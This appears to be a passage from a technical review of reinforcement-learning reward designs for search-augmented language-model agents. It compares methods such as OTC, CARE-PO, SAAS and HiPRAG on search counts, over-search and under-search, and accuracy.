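These formulas protect accuracy within a single episode, but training increases the average reward over many episodes. Suppose one search gives the right answer half the time and three searches always give it. With a bonus of 2 in R1-Searcher++, attempts with one search earn 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 1.5 on average, and attempts with three earn 1. Training then favours one search, even though it is half as accurate.

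The PPO version of OTC would give three searches a higher average reward in this case, because 0.59 is more than 0.5 × 0.87. But three searches earn more than one only if they lead to a correct answer at least about 1.5 times as often. Wang and colleagues argue theoretically that their reward preserves accuracy, but their argument is about an ideal model that answers every question correctly.

Rewarding a model for fewer searches doesn't always make the count fall. In R1-Searcher++, the number of searches dipped slightly, rose for much of the run and then levelled off, while the reward rose and flattened. After supervised training alone, the model made only about one search per question on Bamboogle and MuSiQue. Song and colleagues attribute the rise to the model then learning that searching earned more reward. The group reward, which favours fewer searches, limited the rise but didn't prevent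 it.

The finished agent averaged 1.61 searches over four multi-hop test sets, against 2.30 for R1-Searcher. A language model judged 55.2% of its answers correct, against 52.9% for R1-Searcher. Its average F1 score was 53.7, against 54.5 for R1-Searcher, so accuracy was about the same by that measure.

Only part of the reduction in searches came from the group reward. Without it, the agent made 1.91 searches on Bamboogle instead of 1.74, and 2.37 on MuSiQue instead of 2.06. These increases account for about 40% of the difference from R1-Searcher on Bamboogle and 56% on MuSiQue. The rest probably came mostly from the supervised stage and a prompt to rely on the model's own knowledge first. Removing the group reward also lowered judged accuracy on Bamboogle by 2.4 points, which is only three of the 125 questions.

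Wang and colleagues compared OTC with their own retrained Search-R1 agents. The table gives unweighted averages over the seven usual test sets.

| Starting model | Agent | Searches | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | Search-R1, PPO | 1.72 | 0.292 |
| Qwen2.5-3B base | OTC, PPO | 1.02 | 0.274 |
| Qwen2.5-3B base | OTC, GRPO | 1.33 | 0.370 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Search-R1, PPO | 3.68 | 0.383 |
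| Qwen2.5-7B base | OTC, PPO | 1.47 | 0.398 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | OTC, GRPO | 0.87 | 0.361 |

The 7B PPO agent is the best example, with 60% fewer searches than Search-R1 and slightly higher accuracy. The 7B GRPO agent searched even less, but its Bamboogle score fell from 0.375 to 0.250.

Wang and colleagues show how the three 7B-style strategies can differ on an easy question, whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. All three agents answered correctly. Search-R1 looked up each man and then searched for the whole question, the OTC agent trained with PPO asked about both men in one query, and the OTC agent trained with GRPO answered from memory.

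The size of the saving is less certain, for two reasons. Wang and colleagues changed the prompt as well as the reward, telling the OTC agents to "make every search call count", so the reward may not account for all of the saving. Their 7B Search-R1 agent also searched unusually often. The comparable PPO agent in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* averaged 1.97 searches, and 1.47 would be only 25% below that.

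When the reward includes efficiency, call counts respond faster than accuracy. In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), tool calls dropped quickly under both PPO and GRPO with such a reward. The methods that cut calls most aggressively sometimes had lower or less stable accuracy.

### A fixed budget for each question

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, found a more serious problem when they trained a 27B Qwen3.5 model with their own implementation of OTC's GRPO version. After step 300, the model averaged 0.01 tool calls per episode. In a longer, 1,000-step run, it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training questions fell. Their 4B and 9B versions did not collapse. This result is strong evidence against relying on Wang and colleagues' expectation that OTC would work better as models grew.

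OTC's changing target, n, is a likely cause. If one attempt happens to answer a question correctly without searching, n drops to zero, and every later call lowers the reward for a correct answer to that question. This should happen more often with a larger model, which can answer more questions from memory. Once no attempt makes a call, training has no successful searches to reinforce.

CARE-PO sets a budget for each question before training and never changes it. A language model takes a successful episode, reduces it to the essential steps and counts them. It also lists the pieces of evidence that the agent needs to find. The reward is

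V × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))], with u = calls / budget + (1 − e)

where e is the share of the listed evidence that appears in the agent's tool results. V is 1 for a correct answer and b × e for a wrong one, with b below one third. Exact repeats of earlier calls count twice. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, the factor in square brackets stays between 0.5 and 1.5. A wrong answer therefore always earns less than 0.5, and a correct one always earns more.

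With a budget of three calls and γ set to 1, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 after three calls that find all the evidence, and 1.29 after one call that does. A correct answer from memory also earns 1, because missing all the evidence lowers the reward as much as using all three calls. The agent therefore gains by finding the same evidence in fewer calls, but gets no such bonus for skipping the search.

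Ye and colleagues also add a successful episode from the training data to each group of eight attempts. If most of the attempts fail, this episode scores above the group's average, so training makes its tool calls more likely. If the agent is already doing better, the added episode doesn't directly affect the update, because its advantage can't go below zero.

In one study, 4B, 9B and 27B models were trained with search, page reading, Python and file reading. Calls fell early in training at all three sizes and then fluctuated well above zero. In the 1,000-step run at 27B, the count levelled off at about three calls per episode, and fewer than 1% of episodes had none. The training success rate did not decline.

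Each trained model has a low-effort and a high-effort setting, which the user selects with a tag in the prompt. During training, γ is larger for the low setting, so each extra call is penalized more. The table gives the success rate and average tool calls on GAIA. The OTC result at 27B comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

| Model | Untrained | OTC | CARE-PO, low | CARE-PO, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
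| 4B | 27.5%, 8.27 calls | 28.1%, 4.14 calls | 31.9%, 5.01 calls | 31.9%, 7.60 calls |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 40.6%, 5.01 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.66 calls | 52.1%, 5.57 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

Much of the reduction in calls came from episodes that were failing anyway. The untrained 9B model used up its limit of 20 calls in 15.6% of episodes, nearly always without a correct answer. With the low setting, the trained model reached the limit in 1.4% of episodes. This drop accounts for 58.5% of the total reduction in calls.

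The trained model also searched less when it succeeded, making 57.5% fewer calls on the 37 questions that both versions answered correctly in all three test runs. This comparison uses the same questions before and after training, so it avoids the problem with the QuarkMedSearch averages. It is the best evidence in these studies that training can remove unnecessary calls.

A language model that reviewed the episodes classed 58% of the removed calls as repeats and 20% as otherwise uninformative, but 21% as necessary.

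It's unclear how much of the saving required a special reward. Ye and colleagues compare CARE-PO with untrained models and other methods for saving calls, but not with GRPO under a plain outcome reward. The QuarkMedSearch result suggests that GRPO with a plain reward might also have cut some calls, especially in episodes that reach the limit.

Both settings lowered the 9B model's success rate on four multi-hop test sets that it had not trained on. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it fell from 75.8% to 70.4% with the high setting and to 63.2% with the low one. Ye and colleagues point out that most of these questions need only two hops, which leaves few calls to remove before the agent loses ones it needs. The 4B and 27B models had no significant loss on these sets, but training had also cut their calls less.

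## Do trained agents search more only on questions that need it?

Most trained agents search on nearly every question they could have answered from memory, though they search somewhat more on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones. The average number of searches can rise because agents search more on questions that need it or on questions that don't, so the count has to be split by question.

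### Splitting the average

Suppose half of the test questions are single-hop and half are multi-hop, and an agent starts with one search on each. Later in training, it averages 1.5 searches per question. If it now makes one search on single-hop questions and two on multi-hop ones, all the extra searches went to questions that need a second fact. If it averages 1.5 on both kinds, it has learned to search more regardless of the type of question.

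The rise in searches on single-hop questions measures the general increase, and the change in the gap between single-hop and multi-hop questions measures how far the agent adapts its searching to the question. Ideally, researchers would track both on a fixed set of questions throughout training. DeepResearcher came close by plotting turns by number of hops, while Su compared search counts only between agents that had finished training.

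Su compared eight agents trained on single-hop questions (NQ) with eight trained on multi-hop questions (HotpotQA). The HotpotQA agents averaged more searches on all six test sets, from 0.13 more on TriviaQA to 0.30 more on MuSiQue. On NQ, the difference was 0.19. Su concludes that multi-hop training raises the overall search rate but doesn't teach the agent which questions need more searches.

The table shows five of the eight pairs.

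| Starting model and algorithm | Trained on NQ: single-hop | Trained on NQ: multi-hop | Trained on HotpotQA: single-hop | Trained on HotpotQA: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base, PPO | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3B instruct, GRPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.97 |
| 3B instruct, PPO | 1.46 | 2.04 | 2.24 | 2.78 |
| 7B base, PPO | 1.79 | 2.59 | 1.41 | 2.19 |
| 7B instruct, PPO | 1.53 | 2.40 | 2.03 | 2.87 |

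Su's description fits the pairs well. In seven of the eight, switching to HotpotQA changed the single-hop and multi-hop search counts by amounts within 0.1 of each other. The exception is the 3B instruction-tuned model trained with GRPO, whose count rose by 0.37 on single-hop questions and by 0.97 on multi-hop ones.

The shift varies widely across pairs, though. After HotpotQA training, the four instruction-tuned models averaged about 0.5 more searches on single-hop questions, while the four base models averaged about 0.1 fewer. The 7B base model trained with PPO dropped by 0.4. So the average increase of 0.2 doesn't describe a typical agent. Each combination also seems to come from a single run, and two checkpoints taken at different times in the same run, while search counts are rising, could easily differ by this much on every kind of question.

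The average gap between question types is misleading in the same way. Su's agents averaged 1.40 searches on single-hop questions and 1.89 on multi-hop ones, a gap of 0.49. But five of the eight 3B agents had no gap, the other three had gaps of 0.54 to 0.60, and the 7B agents had gaps of 0.62 to 0.87.

Su considers even the largest gaps small, and contrasts them with an ideal of one search on NQ and four on MuSiQue. That standard seems too strict, because the turn limit allows only three one-query searches and most HotpotQA questions need two facts. An agent that made exactly one search per fact would have a gap not far above one, and the 7B agents' gaps are more than half that size.

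An agent can also produce a gap without recognising that a question is hard. If it searches until the answer turns up, it will search more on multi-hop questions, because the first set of results usually leaves something out. Knowing when to stop is a useful skill, but these averages provide little evidence about whether the agent can tell if it needs to search at all.

Model size doesn't guarantee a gap either. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports search counts for instruction-tuned Search-R1 agents on the same six test sets. The gap is 0.48 for the 3B agent and only 0.13 for the 7B agent, the reverse of what Su's results would suggest. For agents trained with StepSearch, which adds rewards for individual steps, the gap is 0.60 at 3B and 0.91 at 7B.

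### Searching when memory would do

A direct way to test whether an agent searches only when it needs to is to remove the search engine and see which questions it still answers correctly. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with the released 7B Search-R1 agent. The agent answered 27.6% of the test questions correctly from memory, but when it had the search engine, it searched on every one of those questions.

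Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own 7B agents. On questions that the model could answer without help, Search-R1 still searched 82.8% of the time and StepSearch 99.9%. Oddly, Search-R1 searched less often on these questions when they were multi-hop (75.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA) than when they were single-hop (97.9% on NQ).

They also tracked this during training with an outcome reward. The share of episodes with no search fell almost to zero by step 50, and the share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence grew to about half. That figure may be specific to this run, since the equivalent rate for their finished 7B Search-R1 agent was 18.9%. Still, the search count in this run clearly rose partly because the agent made searches it didn't need.

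A model's need to search can fall during training. In Tang and colleagues' preliminary experiments, the share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. An agent that searched only when it needed to would have skipped more searches as that share rose.

Outcome rewards give an agent little reason to search only when it needs to, since they don't depend on how many searches it makes. They can also reinforce searches that contributed nothing to the answer. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* reports that the stored Wikipedia lacked some of the supporting documents for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably often from memory. Every attempt was correct on 831 of them, so GRPO made no update from those. The other 866 had both correct and incorrect attempts,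 so GRPO reinforced the correct ones, including any searches in them.

Tang and colleagues tried to train agents directly to search only when a question needs it. Their method, SAAS, samples some attempts at each question with search turned off. If at least two of these are correct, every search in a correct attempt with search turned on lowers the reward. If none is correct but some attempts with search are, only searches beyond the fewest that produced a correct answer are penalized. Training starts without these penalties and adds them only after accuracy has stopped improving.

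This brought the 7B agent's search rate on questions whose answers it already knew down to 45.9%. Compared with Search-R1, the 3B agent made an average of 0.42 fewer searches per single-hop question and 0.29 fewer per multi-hop question. The gap between multi-hop and single-hop questions grew only from 0.48 to 0.61 searches, even though the reward was designed to treat questions differently.

A lower search count doesn't prove that an agent can judge when it needs to search. Lin and colleagues trained a 3B agent with a penalty of 0.05 per search on correct answers, which mostly taught it to guess. The agent averaged 0.77 searches and skipped searching on 76.8% of the questions it could answer alone, but when it skipped, its answer was right only 36.1% of the time.

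AdaSearch first trains the model to answer with and without search, then separately trains it to predict whether its memory will suffice. When the resulting agent skipped a search, it was right 45.1% of the time, which is better but still under half. Always searching remained the most accurate policy, with an exact match score of 38.1%, against 36.0% for AdaSearch and 33.2% for the agent with the simple penalty.

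### Judging one search at a time

An agent may need its first search on a question but not its second, so the study that introduced β-GRPO, a variant of GRPO, evaluated individual steps rather than whole questions. A step is an over-search if the model searches for something it could have supplied itself, and an under-search if it fails to look up something it needed.

To detect over-search, the researchers removed a search's results and told the model to continue from its own knowledge. If it could still supply what the search had provided, the search was unnecessary. By this test, one agent could have avoided searching in 27.7% of its search steps. (This is a share of steps. The similar-looking 27.6% for Search-R1 above is a share of questions.)

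β-GRPO tries to reduce both errors through the model's confidence. The researchers had found that agents tended to answer more accurately when they were more certain about their search decisions. The method takes the lowest token probability in an episode's search queries as its confidence, and rewards a correct answer only if that confidence clears a threshold. If one query contains a token with a probability of 0.3, the episode's confidence can't exceed 0.3, however sure the model was of everything else.

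A 3B model trained this way had an average exact-match score 4% higher than the baseline, with 1.21% fewer over-searches and 7.33% fewer under-searches. The effect on over-search is small, possibly because of how confidence is measured. A model can be very sure how to word a query about something it already knows, but may be unsure how to spell an obscure name that it should look up.

Some of the same researchers later replaced the over-search test. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the old test brittle because the added instruction can clash with the agent's earlier reasoning and produce poor text. The new test gives the model the search query as a standalone question, and another language model judges whether the answer matches what the agent concluded after searching. For under-search, a language model checks for errors in each step the agent took without searching.

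Under the new test, agents trained without any reward for good search decisions had over-search rates of only 3.8% to 8.4%. Part of the drop is probably due to differences between the tests. For example, an agent might read where a singer was born and then search again to confirm it. The agent doesn't need the second search, because it can still see the earlier passage. But the new test gives it only the question, which it may not be able to answer without the passage, so the second search counts as necessary.

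On the same test, HiPRAG cut over-search from 5.2% to 2.3% for a 7B model trained with GRPO. Wu and colleagues report a larger drop, from over 27% to 2.3%, but the 27% figure comes from an older test.

The under-search rates should also be read cautiously. They are shares of the steps in which an agent did not search, and agents that search almost constantly have few such steps. One baseline agent's rates on individual test sets include 0%, 33.3% and 66.7%, which appear to be calculated from very few steps. An error in a step without a search may also be a reasoning mistake that no search would have fixed.

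HiPRAG gives a correct, well-formatted answer a bonus of up to 0.4, proportional to the share of steps that are neither over-searches nor under-searches. The table shows the effect of limiting the bonus to one of these two errors. All four agents started from the 3B instruction-tuned model and were trained with PPO, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

| Errors covered by the bonus | Over-search rate | Under-search rate | Accuracy |
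|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.1% | 47.5% | 59.3% |
| Over-search only | 4.9% | 52.7% | 58.8% |
| Under-search only | 6.6% | 16.9% | 63.3% |
| Both | 4.9% | 38.1% | 64.1% |

When training discouraged only unnecessary searches, the agent became worse at recognising necessary ones. In this experiment at least, missed searches did more harm than unnecessary ones. HiPRAG also averaged fewer searches (1.75) than β-GRPO (2.15) or Search-R1 (2.45).

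### Unnecessary in hindsight

All of these tests use information that the agent didn't have. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after a search. If it can't tell which of its remembered answers are correct, searching every time is sensible and raises accuracy by 20 percentage points. Yet a test that removes the search engine will count 70% of those searches as unnecessary.

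*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) gives an example of a search the model may not have needed. Asked a question about the album *Donker Mag*, the model writes that it isn't immediately familiar with the album, and searches. In a separate attempt without the search tool, it readily connects the album with the group Die Antwoord. The paper treats the search as a failure to recognise what the model knows. But given the doubt the model expressed, searching was reasonable. Any fault lies in how well the model predicts what it will remember.

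*KbSD* (2026) points out that one correct answer from memory doesn't show whether the model's knowledge is stable or brittle. A model that answers a question correctly in only one of four tries should normally search, even if it happens to be right the one time it is tested.

Lin and colleagues varied how often a model had to answer a question correctly from memory before they trained it to skip the search. Raising this threshold from 10% to 90% increased the average number of searches from 0.99 to 1.21 and exact match from 35.8% to 36.8%. Scores at the thresholds in between didn't rise smoothly, so this is weak evidence that some searches on "known" questions are worth making.

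In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) examine when more searching stops improving accuracy over a whole set of questions. They avoid labelling single searches because a model can reach a correct answer for the wrong reasons or switch between right and wrong answers as results come in. For OpenAI's o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at around seven searches and then levelled off.

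Half of their questions had no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. On these, o4-mini became less likely to decline to answer as it was allowed more searches. A model can therefore search many times on a question that doesn't need any searches. This method can identify a wasteful search limit, but not which searches below that limit were wasted.

A rising average under an outcome reward is good evidence that the agent has learned to search more, and often that searching more increased reward over the training questions as a whole. To show that the agent searches only when it needs to, the count would have to be tracked on a fixed set of questions, rising where the model lacks a fact and falling where its memory is reliable. In the outcome-reward run by Tang and colleagues, episodes without a search almost disappeared while the model became able to answer more questions on its own.
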